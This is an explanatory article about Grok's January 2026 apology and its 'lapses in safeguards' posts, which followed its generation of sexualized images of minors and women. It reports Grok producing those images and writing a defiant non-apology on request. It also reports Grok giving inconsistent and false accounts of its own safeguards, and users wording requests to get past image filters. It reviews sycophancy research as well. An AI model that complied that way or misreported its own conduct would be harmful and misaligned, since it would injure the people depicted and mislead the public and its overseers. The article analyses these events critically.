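# Grok's apology and its "lapses in safeguards" posts: when a chatbot speaks for its developer

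## What is Grok, and what was it doing at the end of 2025?

Grok is a chatbot, a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, released it in November 2023. People can use it through an app or a website, or publicly on X (formerly Twitter), where it replies from the account @grok. On January 1, 2026, that account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two girls that Grok had generated a few days earlier. Another post the next day contained the phrase "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes. The technology site Futurism noted that week that many news outlets took the apology as Grok speaking for xAI.

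### Grok, xAI and X

xAI makes Grok, and a separate company, X Corp., runs X. Musk controls both. The clearest account of how they fit together comes from a regulator that investigated them over the images, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), in *Commissioner-initiated complaints*, a report of findings under the country's privacy law for businesses. Since March 28, 2025 the two have been sister companies under one parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. On February 2, 2026, a month after the apology, Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the direct owner of that parent.

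xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk announced a further change, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). In the weeks around the apology, Grok's developer was still called xAI and did not yet belong to SpaceX. Because of the corporate structure, "the company" can mean either of two firms, and a statement from X's safety team is not strictly a statement from Grok's developer.

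### How Grok produces text

Grok runs on a language model, a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, picks a likely one such as "Paris", adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It can write whole letters and essays this way. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on the same kind of model. On its help page for Grok, X describes the method in similar terms, adds that Grok can search public posts and the web while answering, and warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information". X also advertises Grok's "dash of rebellion" there, so some cheekiness is part of the product.

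The text a user gives the model is called a prompt, and what the model writes back is its response. Grok wrote the January 1 apology in response to a user's prompt for "a heartfelt apology note", according to news coverage quoted in 512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content*.

The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every user's prompt. Users do not see these instructions in the conversation, but xAI publishes system prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the company's page now calls it SpaceXAI.

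In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison recorded that xAI had added an instruction requiring Grok's responses to stem from its own independent analysis. xAI explained that when users asked "What do you think?", the model had been searching for what xAI or Musk might have said on the topic, in order "to align itself with the company". So about six months before the apology, xAI had already treated Grok's searches for the company's opinion as a fault to correct.

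### How the @grok account works

A user tags @grok in a post or reply on X. The model takes that text as its prompt and writes an answer, which appears publicly in the same thread under Grok's name. The other two ways to use Grok are a chat window inside X and a standalone app and website. What Grok writes or draws there stays out of public view unless the user shares it.

xAI operates the account. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the service consists of generating content in response to a user's prompt and "the automatic posting of that content" on X. Software filters screen some requests and some outputs, but no employee approves a reply before it goes up.

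*Grok in the Wild*, a study by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025, shortly after xAI had opened the feature to all users. Over the three months of the study, the account answered about 62% of such requests. If that share held in the August week, Grok published about 4.4 million replies, or about seven every second.

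Most of these replies get little attention. Half of those that Mei and colleagues followed had 20 or fewer views after two days, so the apology, which made international news, was very unusual. Most of the requests were mundane. The researchers sorted 41,735 interactions and found that users wanted information in about half of them and asked Grok to check a fact in a little over a fifth. They also identified a recurring role that they called "Platform Insider", in which Grok supplies details about X and its users. People were therefore already in the habit of asking Grok about X before the events that led to the apology.

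A generated reply is a post that the model writes in answer to a user, with no person at the company choosing the words. A company statement is one that a person with authority at xAI or X wrote or approved for publication. The two can look much the same on screen. In the first days of January, the German broadcaster DW quoted a generated reply in which Grok wrote that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "is illegal and prohibited". CSAM is sexual imagery of minors and, under many laws, includes realistic generated imagery.

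On January 3, X Safety, an official X account, posted a company statement that "We take action against illegal content on X", including CSAM, as quoted in Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026). That statement and Grok's "lapses in safeguards" posts both sound like they came from a press office, and a reader scrolling past would struggle to tell which a person had written. The account name does not fully settle this, since xAI staff have at times posted as @grok.

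### The editing feature and the requests of late December

Grok gained its image features in stages, according to a timeline from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Grok could generate images from August 2024. From March 2025 users could ask the @grok account to generate images, and about a month later they could ask it to edit existing ones. In July 2025 xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a real person's face recognizable in edited images.

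The misuse in December had a precedent. Digital Camera World later reported that an investigative report in May 2025 had shown the account undressing people in photographs on request and posting the results publicly. Grok began refusing such requests after the investigative report came out.

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI rolled out an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including those posted by other people. The user typed a change and got the altered picture back within seconds. The feature was on by default and photo owners could not opt out, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025).

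Two changes seem to have happened at about this time, and accounts of the episode often confuse them. One was the button, which sent users to Grok's separate website, where the result was not published unless they chose to post it. The other concerned the @grok account, which publishes whatever it makes. Lawyers for a South Carolina woman allege in a class-action complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), that editing by tagging @grok had been limited to paying subscribers until xAI opened it to every X user on December 24. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but it is consistent with xAI's decision on January 8 to limit image generation through the account to paying users. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the concerns arose mainly from use of the @grok account.

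Within days users were tagging @grok under photographs of women, and sometimes children, and asking for versions with little or no clothing. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and the requests surged. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that the account produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and judge at least 1.8 million of them to be sexualized images of women. Other tools could already make such pictures, but Grok also had a ready audience because, as researchers told Fortune (2026), it had a distribution system built into X.

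xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had got around Grok's safeguards by wording their requests innocently. The lawyers in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* point instead to Grok's published system prompt. Under that prompt, Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions specified otherwise. The lawyers write that a separate safety instruction ruled out CSAM but did not mention fake images of real women.

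Both explanations can be true, but the Commissioner did not accept the first as an excuse. It found that the companies had released the tool without properly assessing the risks. xAI's own privacy assessment had rated the occasional sexualized fake a "low" risk. It had also left out the @grok account, because xAI considered the account only "an alternative means of access" to existing functions. xAI's reasoning did not account for the fact that the account publishes its output as public posts under Grok's name.

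### The image of December 28

The apology concerned one of these images. CBS News, in *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*, and Ars Technica, in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), both describe the image by quoting the apology. According to the apology, on December 28, 2025, Grok generated and shared, at a user's prompt, a picture of two young girls in "sexualized attire", with "estimated ages" of 12 to 16. Because Grok generated the apology, the usual description of the image, including the ages, is also generated text.

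December 28 is also the day xAI and X Corp. say they became aware of the problem and began to investigate. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the text of IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* both date the apology to that day. Both appear to give the date mentioned in the post instead of the date it was published. The copy embedded in the IBTimes UK article is dated January 1, 2026.

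The four-day difference matters to how the apology came about. An apology on December 28 would have looked like a prompt reaction to a discovery. By January 1, the images had been spreading for days and xAI had not publicly explained them. Gizmodo observed that people turned to Grok for an explanation instead.

Users naturally turned to the @grok account, because xAI runs it, it bears the name of xAI's product, and it had published the images. xAI, however, told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @grok was "in many ways" like any other user account on X, and that the person who prompts Grok for an image is the one properly regarded as generating it. The Commissioner rejected that argument for images and held both companies accountable. Nobody had yet asked whether the argument applied to Grok's text. But users were now asking the account about xAI's own failure, and it replied to anyone,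 publicly and in xAI's name, without anyone at xAI reading the answers first.

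## What was posted, at whose request, and what did the company itself say?

In the first days of January 2026, Grok generated at least seven replies for various users about the sexualized images of children, and the replies were inconsistent with one another. Grok wrote about safeguards that had failed. People at xAI and X published much less, and most of it put the fault elsewhere, with Musk and X's safety account blaming users who broke the law.

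Grok wrote the apology and the post about "lapses in safeguards" on different days in response to different prompts, and only the apology followed a request to apologize. News stories often combined the two.

### The apology and the refusal to apologize

The apology is the best-documented exchange. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* gives both the full reply and the user's request, which told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok addressed its reply to "Dear Community" and signed it "Sincerely, Grok". It wrote "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025", described the image of the two girls, and stated that this had "violated ethical standards and potentially US laws on CSAM". It attributed the incident to "a failure in safeguards" and added "I'm sorry for any harm caused".

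Nearly all of this is in the first person singular, as though Grok were the wrongdoer. Only the last sentence, "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues," describes anything people at the company were doing.

The request affects how the note should be read, because it determined the genre and tone in advance. CBS News did not mention the request and wrote that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility".

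The copy in IBTimes UK is dated Thursday, January 1, but The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* dates the apology to Wednesday, December 31. Both could be right, since a post from Wednesday evening in New York would be dated Thursday in London.

The Daily Beast also words the request differently, as a demand for a "sincere apology". Techdirt's version, a request for a "heartfelt apology note", is probably accurate, because Landymore quotes the same phrase in *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children*.

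Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* reported that the apology had more than five million views. It also speculated that the right prompt could get Grok to defend the images. A user did this in the replies to the apology by asking for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced a second letter to the "Dear Community". "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal," it wrote. It told anyone who couldn't handle innovation to log off, and signed the letter "Unapologetically, Grok". Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the clownish Star Wars character. Techdirt doesn't give dates for these versions, but they must have come after the original apology.

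The defiant letter also has a sentence about the company: "xAI is revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities." Grok wrote both this sneer and the promise of a review on the same account, for users who had asked for the posts, so anyone who takes the promise as xAI's word needs a reason not to treat the sneer the same way.

### Thursday's replies: "isolated cases" and "no system is 100% foolproof"

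On Thursday, January 1, a user asked Grok whether it had generated such pictures of minors. Grok's answer began with "I've reviewed recent interactions". It described "isolated cases" in which people had requested and received "AI images depicting minors in minimal clothing", and it included the user's own example among them. It then wrote, "xAI has safeguards, but improvements are ongoing to block such requests entirely."

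The Daily Beast's report of the exchange paraphrases the user's question without quoting it. In the paraphrase, the user asks about facts, and nothing suggests a request for remorse.

CBS News and Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026) also dates this reply to Thursday. But a widely carried Reuters story, Mishra and Sriram's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026), opened with Grok saying on Friday that lapses had resulted in the images. That sentence combines Thursday's reply about isolated cases with Friday's reply about lapses, which moves the first reply to Friday and creates a causal claim found in neither reply as quoted. The inference is fair, and in the apology Grok had blamed "a failure in safeguards" for the December 28 image. But the reporters were the ones who linked the lapses to the wider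 set of images.

"Isolated" was a poor description. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1 and found that 2%, or around 400, showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, Associated Press).

Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organization against sexual violence, told CBS News that xAI was "minimizing the impact" by calling the cases isolated. His objection to the word was sound, but the word came from Grok and does not appear in anything the press quoted from a person at xAI or X that week.

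Grok wrote at least one more reassuring reply on Thursday, Mishra and Sriram report. It told a user that advanced filters and monitoring could prevent most cases, although "no system is 100% foolproof", and that xAI was prioritizing improvements and reviewing details users had shared. The Reuters story does not include what this user had asked.

Other replies were much less favorable to the company. Axios quotes a Grok post warning that xAI could face "potential DOJ probes or lawsuits" (DOJ is the US Department of Justice). IBTimes UK reports that Grok also listed possible penalties of five to twenty or more years in prison, fines of up to $250,000 and mandatory registration as a sex offender. These replies read more like the work of an outside commentator than of a press office, but they came from the same account as the reassurances.

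### Friday's reply: "lapses in safeguards"

Grok posted the episode's best-known phrase, "lapses in safeguards", on the morning of Friday, January 2. According to Gizmodo, it was replying to a user who had reported more CSAM. Landymore adds that the user had been flagging the problem to Grok for several days. Neither quotes the user's message, so press coverage gives only an outline of this prompt, although anyone can check the apology's prompt nearly word for word.

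Grok began "We appreciate you raising this" and continued, "As noted, we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." It said that CSAM was illegal and directed the user to the FBI and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, according to Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. Landymore quotes another line, "xAI is committed to preventing such issues."

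Of all Grok's replies, this one most resembles a company statement. In the apology and in Thursday's answer about isolated cases, Grok wrote "I" for itself and "xAI" for the company. Here it wrote that "we" had found faults and were repairing them, work that only xAI's staff could do. Landymore calls this a royal "we". The reply also reads like one from customer service, since it opens with thanks and ends with addresses for reporting.

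Nobody is known to have asked Grok for the statement about lapses in safeguards. A user complained, and Grok answered as the party responsible. The easiest objection to the apology, that a user requested it, therefore doesn't apply to this statement.

Still, the evidence suggests that Grok generated the reply, rather than xAI staff, who occasionally post from the account. Gizmodo, Landymore and Gold all treat it as Grok's output, and none of them reports anyone at xAI claiming to have written it. Gizmodo warned that a user's post had prompted the reply and that it was not an official acknowledgement. Gold's sources at X and xAI said that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly.

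The words "As noted" imply an earlier notice, but the only earlier acknowledgements in the press accounts are Grok's own replies and a short post by one xAI employee.

On the same Friday, Grok told another user the opposite. "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis or intimate scenarios," it wrote, because that would break ethical guidelines and the law. The Daily Beast, which quotes this reply, had found no pictures of minors in bikinis among Grok's recent images, but it had also reviewed screenshots in which Grok complied with users' requests to undress a 14-year-old actress. Judging by those screenshots, the denial was false. It got far less attention than the reply about lapses, although the same account posted both and there is no more reason to treat one as xAI's position than the other.

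### "Legacy Media Lies"

Reporters who wrote to xAI for comment received a three-word email, "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters, CBS News, Gizmodo, CNN, the Associated Press and The Daily Beast reported getting it. Gold describes it as an automated reply to all press inquiries.

Some outlets made xAI's automatic reply sound more like an answer than it was. Reuters wrote that xAI "replied with the message", and Gizmodo wrote that xAI "told" it the words. The reply goes out to every inquiry before anyone has read the question, so it cannot deny any particular story, although a reader could take these reports to mean that xAI denied the one about the images. Somebody at xAI did choose the words, and to that extent they are the company's in a way that Grok's replies are not. They express an attitude to the press and contain no information about the images.

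Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) and Axios reported only that xAI had not responded. The two outlets may have received nothing, or they may have received the automatic email and not counted it as a response. The Daily Beast also emailed xAI's safety team. Another automatic reply referred it to the child safety team, which did not immediately respond.

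### What people at xAI and X wrote

The newsletter writer Parker Molloy concluded in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, published within days of the apology, that the automatic email was the company's only communication and that "no one at xAI said anything". That is right with one exception.

On January 1, an X user complained that it was "wildly irresponsible" to offer a feature that put people in bikinis without properly preventing its use on children. An xAI employee, whom Gold does not name, thanked the user and wrote, "The team is looking into further tightening our gaurdrails [sic]." The reply also qualifies Techdirt's claim that there was no evidence at all that xAI saw any failure or was changing anything.

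The employee's reply qualifies these claims only slightly. The employee was answering one user, and nothing in Gold's account indicates that xAI had authorized the reply or that the employee could speak for the company. The employee said the team was "looking into" tighter guardrails, which is not a promise to tighten them, whereas Grok wrote a day later that "we" had identified the lapses and were urgently fixing them. xAI had also lost some of the people best placed to explain what had gone wrong. Gold reports that three members of its small safety team, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures in the weeks before the surge.

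Musk, meanwhile, was posting about Grok's pictures but not about the children in them. Within hours of the apology, Gizmodo notes, he reposted a Grok image of a SpaceX rocket in a bikini, commenting, according to The Daily Beast, "Kind hot ngl" ("not gonna lie"). On Friday he shared a toaster in a bikini. When a writer remarked that Grok's viral moment was a little different from "the Ghibli one", a 2025 craze for having ChatGPT redraw photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio, Musk answered "Way funnier". These jokes are weak evidence of what he thought about the images of minors, but they show that xAI's chief executive was following Grok's image trend closely while the apology circulated. The press found no post in which he backed the apology.

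By January 3, Musk had commented on someone else's post that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X Safety then said that X takes such content down, permanently bans the accounts behind it and involves the police and local governments where needed. According to Chan, it also repeated Musk's warning.

These were the first public statements from people with clear authority, and they were about what users do. In the passages Gold and Chan quote, neither Musk nor X Safety mentions a fault in Grok's safeguards, a repair to them, or Grok's apology. Chan notes that X did not deny that the images existed. Gold credits the X Safety statement to "Musk and xAI", though it appeared under X's name. The press quoted nothing issued in xAI's own name by January 3 except the automatic email.

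xAI was capable of explaining Grok's failures when it wanted to. Landymore points out that it had done so after Grok began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025. Blaming users had a precedent too. When Grok posted antisemitic material that July, Axios recalls, Musk put it down to user manipulation.

Musk still blamed users later in January. On January 14, the company posted that "We have implemented technological measures" against editing real people into revealing clothing, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The same day, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked pictures of minors made by Grok: "Literally zero." He also dared users to break Grok's image moderation. Several quickly did, Huo reported for NPR, and Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" for the lapses. The companies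 later gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada much the same explanation, citing "adversarial users".

Musk's denial could be true even if every picture described in Grok's posts existed. He denied knowing of *naked* images, whereas Grok had apologized for an image of two girls in "sexualized attire" and, on Thursday, had described minors "in minimal clothing". He also did not rule out that Grok had made naked images without his knowledge.

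The lawyers suing xAI did not treat Grok's apology as a confession by the company, although they could have used one. *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI* describes a class-action complaint, which states that xAI never took responsibility or admitted any mistake, "as any morally responsible business would do". Portraying xAI as unrepentant helps the plaintiffs' case, but their description matches what people at xAI and X are known to have written.

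### The record in order of time

| Date | Speaker | Words | Prompt or occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31 or January 1 | Grok | "a failure in safeguards"; "xAI is reviewing" | Request for "a heartfelt apology note" | Techdirt; date from The Daily Beast and IBTimes UK |
| After the apology, day not given | Grok | "Unapologetically, Grok" | Request for "a defiant non-apology" | Techdirt |
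| January 1 | Grok | "isolated cases" | Question whether it had generated such images of minors (paraphrase) | The Daily Beast |
| January 1 | Grok | "no system is 100% foolproof" | A user's post, content not reported | Mishra and Sriram |
| January 1 | xAI employee | "looking into further tightening our gaurdrails" | A user's complaint about the feature | Gold |
| By January 2 | Grok | "potential DOJ probes or lawsuits" | Not reported | Axios |
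| January 2 | Grok | "we've identified lapses in safeguards" | A user's report of more images (paraphrase) | Gizmodo; Landymore |
| January 2 | Grok | "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis" | A user's post, content not reported | The Daily Beast |
| From January 2 | xAI, automatic email | "Legacy Media Lies" | Any press inquiry | Mishra and Sriram; Gold |
| By January 3 | Musk | "the same consequences" | Comment on another post | Gold |
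| January 3 | X Safety | "We take action against illegal content on X" | Follow-up to Musk's comment | Gold; Chan |
| January 14 | Musk | "Literally zero" | Criticism of Grok's images | Musk's post on X |
| January 14 | Company post on X | "We have implemented technological measures" | Announcement of new limits | Bloomberg Law |

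## Why did the same chatbot write both an apology and a refusal to apologize?

Grok wrote both letters because users asked for both. A language model continues the text it receives, and developers train chatbots to follow a request with the thing requested. The regret in one letter and the scorn in the other came from the requests. Grok probably included the sentence about xAI's review for much the same reason, since letters of apology usually contain something like it. Friday's reply about "lapses in safeguards" is harder to explain because no user is known to have asked for it.

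### From request to reply

When someone tags @grok, the software around the model combines the system prompt, posts from the thread, any search results and the user's prompt into one long text. The model then replies by continuing this text. What xAI's staff are doing that day can affect the reply only if some trace of it is in that text or in the model's earlier training.

Earlier posts in a thread can strongly affect Grok's replies. After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI published an explanation through the @grok account, which Willison (2025) quotes. xAI said that an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user had led Grok to "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread", even when it should have refused. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Both explanations were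 convenient for xAI because they put some of the blame on users, and both described a fault that xAI said it was correcting. They don't establish how Grok was set up six months later, but they show that xAI knew how strongly the surrounding posts could steer a reply.

Search probably matters less when the subject is Grok itself. That same July, Willison recorded a new instruction for Grok to avoid searching the web or X when users asked about its own behavior.

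Each word the model writes then limits which words are likely to come next. After "Dear Community, I deeply regret", the words "an incident" are likely and a joke about pixels is very unlikely. Each letter is therefore consistent from greeting to signature, although the two letters contradict each other. The user who wanted defiance asked for it underneath the apology, so the apology was probably part of the text that Grok continued, but the explicit request for the opposite outweighed it.

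Training makes a chatbot almost certain to write the kind of text it is asked for. In the first stage, a model learns only to predict text. Given "write a heartfelt apology note", a model at that stage might well continue with a second writing exercise, as if the words came from a worksheet. Developers then train it on examples of requests paired with suitable answers, and on ratings of which answers people prefer. After that, the model responds to a request for an apology by writing one, unless the developer has also trained it to refuse that kind of request. Developers have little reason to do so, since people need to write apologies to landlords, customers and friends every day. Molloy describes the result in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* as "something that looks like an apology".

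### How the company gets into the letter

Corporate apologies tend to express regret, describe the incident, concede that it broke some standard, blame a failure of process, and promise that the company is looking into it. A model trained on many such apologies can produce the promise as easily as the regret. The user had asked Grok to explain what happened, not what xAI was doing about it, but Grok wrote "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues" where a corporate apology normally has its promise.

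The defiant letter has nearly the same skeleton. Both texts are in Techdirt.

| Part of the letter | When a user asked for a heartfelt apology | When a user asked for a defiant non-apology |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Dear Community" | "Dear Community" |
| The event | "an AI image of two young girls" | "an AI image I generated" |
| How serious it was | "violated ethical standards and potentially US laws" | "It's just pixels" |
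| The people affected | "I'm sorry for any harm caused" | "Some folks got upset" |
| The company | "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues" | "xAI is revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities" |
| Signature | "Sincerely, Grok" | "Unapologetically, Grok" |

The two letters differ in content as well as tone. The defiant one leaves out the date, the girls and their ages, so a reader who saw only that letter would not learn that the image showed children. xAI appears in the same position in both letters, but its actions change to fit the tone.

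Friday's reply instead follows the customer-service pattern. It opens with thanks, which commits the rest of the reply to an employee's point of view. "We've identified" and "urgently fixing" follow naturally from that. So does "As noted", a phrase that customer-service staff often use and that a model can write even when nothing has been noted.

The promises may still be true, since companies that are repairing something use the same stock phrases. The pattern explains how Grok could have written the promises without any repair, but it doesn't show whether there was one.

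### One set of facts, several requests

The opposing letters amount to a natural experiment, in which one factor happens to change while the rest stay the same. The letters concerned the same December 28 image, and no one has reported that xAI changed its safeguards or plans between letters. The users' requests did change, and Grok's account of its developer changed with them.

Users who requested a Jar Jar Binks version were changing only the manner of the apology, not its stance. Grok complied with those requests too, so users could change the original's solemn tone as easily as its remorse.

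This comparison is a rough experiment. The defiant letter came later in the thread, so the context differed as well as the request. Model output is also partly random, and only one text was published for each of the two main requests. Techdirt collected requests that Grok granted, so its examples don't show how often Grok refused. Three successful requests are too few to support Techdirt's conclusion that Grok will "basically generate any content you want".

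The two letters would probably look the same whether or not xAI had any plans, but they do not prove that Grok knew nothing of xAI's plans. A human ghostwriter who knew all about a review at xAI could also have written both letters, leaving the review out of the defiant one because it would have spoiled the effect.

### What a requested apology is worth as evidence

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that xAI has begun a fix. Suppose also that when a user asks Grok for an apology, Grok writes one that promises improvement 95% of the time, whether or not xAI has begun a fix.

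In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this, xAI has begun a fix in 300, and Grok apologizes in 285 of those. Grok also apologizes in 665 of the 700 cases with no fix. A real fix therefore accompanies 285 of the 950 apologies, or 30%, the same as the reader's initial estimate.

Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1. A reader updates by multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio, so the odds stay at 30 to 70.

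The result assumes that the two probabilities are equal. They may not be quite equal, but a small difference would hardly matter. Suppose Grok always apologized when there was a fix and did so 95% of the time when there was none. The ratio would be about 1.05, and the reader's estimate that there was a fix would rise from 30% to 31%. A reply that Grok gives nearly every time someone requests it is weak evidence of anything except the request.

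The table sets this against two messages that would be informative.

| Message (all figures invented) | Chance of it if a fix has begun | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok apologizes on request | 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% |
| The same, slightly more often when there is a fix | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 31% |
| xAI's press office announces a fix | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
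| Grok names a specific, dated change | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% |

A press office is more reliable because its staff can find out whether a fix exists, and because a false announcement could harm the company. Press offices do sometimes mislead, which accounts for the 10%, but they are less likely to announce a fix when there is none, and that is enough to make their announcements informative.

The last row is about Grok itself. A chatbot's words can be informative when a fix would change what the model writes. For instance, xAI might put a notice about the repair into the system prompt, or publish one that Grok could find. Grok might then mention that xAI had blocked a certain kind of edit on a certain day. It could also make up such a detail, which is why the table allows 2%, but other people can at least test a claim about a dated change. The apology's "reviewing" and Friday's "urgently fixing"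 give neither a date nor a specific change.

A ratio of 1 also gives no reason to lower belief in the claim. A reader who began at 30% should not drop to zero on learning that a user had asked for the apology. Landymore calls Grok's apologies and promises "almost certainly complete hokum", partly because the apology answered a request for one. That reason is enough if "hokum" means that the words carry no weight, but the conclusion that xAI was fixing nothing needs other evidence, such as the images that Grok was still producing.

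### The replies that nobody asked to be apologies

Someone could accept all this about the apology and still trust the replies of January 1 and 2, which answered a question and a complaint. Grok mentioned the ongoing "improvements" and the urgent fixes without being asked, and unprompted details seem like stronger evidence than requested ones.

The objection is partly right, and there is now a fair amount of research for judging how far. This research concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether the form of a prompt matters when its content stays the same. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds,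 and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. They put the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then had two of these models grade the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and the score rose as users expressed more certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced".

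On this evidence, Thursday's user led Grok less than the user who prompted the apology did, because Thursday's user asked a question. Friday's user seems to have led it more than Thursday's, having reported a problem for days, which is closer to expressing a conviction than to asking a question. The comparison is limited because the press only paraphrased both users' posts, and Dubois and colleagues avoided topics with a correct answer.

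Thursday's question was not neutral either. CBS News quotes Grok's answer as including the words "like the example you referenced", so the user had referred to a specific example. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift toward a claim in the text they are given, whether or not it is presented as the user's own belief, and shift further when the claim seems better supported. An example in the thread can therefore influence the answer even if the user expresses no opinion.

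A user's opinion can sway chatbots even on questions with a definite answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, first alone and then with a right or wrong opinion attached. Every model did worse when the opinion was wrong. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered average accuracy by 0.29, leaving it at 0.28, about half its original level. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 0.16.

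Part of the larger drop may be innocent, since someone who has just been told what "we" think could reasonably repeat it when asked what "we" think. But something similar happened with Grok's letters. The wording of a request determines what counts as a good answer, and that answer may be a poor guide to the facts.

Neither of these experiments included Grok, but *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested several versions of it among 106 models, from July 2026 on. The prompts were about small personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. When the user announced a choice before asking about it ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models.

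However, models do not give way to every hint. When the user sought agreement with "Luna is the better choice, right?", many newer models agreed less than they did when the question was neutral. Relative to the neutral question, agreement changed by plus 5 points in Grok 4.20, plus 11 in 4.3 and minus 3 in 4.7. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement again in nearly every model. Parikh also tested four openly published model families at successive stages of training. In all four, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant increased agreement with a user's stated choice.

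These experiments all measure agreement, which explains only part of Friday's reply. Grok accepted the user's report of sexualized images of children, but the report was true, so deferring to it was not a fault. Grok also added the claim about xAI identifying and repairing lapses, though the user is not known to have mentioned either. The customer-service pattern explains that addition better than sycophancy does. The addition may still have mattered to the user. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic answers made people more certain of what they already believed without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

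Grok's other replies that Friday also count against reading the admission as a report. In the morning it wrote that "we" had found lapses. *Grok Attributes Surge In Sexual Images To Lapse In Safeguards* (Ashraf, 2026) reports that in the afternoon it told another user, "My safeguards block such generations", and added that it erred on the side of caution in borderline cases. The afternoon reply doesn't suggest that xAI had fixed the lapses in the meantime, since it mentions no repair and describes the safeguards as though they had always worked. The flat denial that The Daily Beast quotes from the same day also conflicts with the morning's admission. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two letters because the users' wording is missing, but it does show that Grok's account of its own safeguards was inconsistent even when, as far as anyone knows, no user had requested a particular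 stance.

The deeper problem with the objection is that it assumes a chatbot that is less led is better informed. To use the invented numbers again, Grok might mention ongoing improvements only 60% of the time when asked an open question, so the user has clearly not dictated the answer. But if Grok mentions them 60% of the time whether or not xAI is improving something, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.60, which is again 1, and the reader's estimate stays at 30%.

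A careful user could have further reduced the influence of the wording by asking Grok the same thing as a question, as a complaint and as a request for a denial. Answers that changed with the wording would have been a warning, and even consistent answers would have been only partly reassuring, because a model can repeat a plausible guess about its developer as consistently as a fact.

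## Could Grok know what had gone wrong or what xAI was doing about it?

Grok could have learned of the December 28 image, because it was public, and inferred from it that some safeguard had failed. But Grok could only guess what xAI's staff were doing about the failure, unless somebody had described that in text the model received.

### What Grok had to go on

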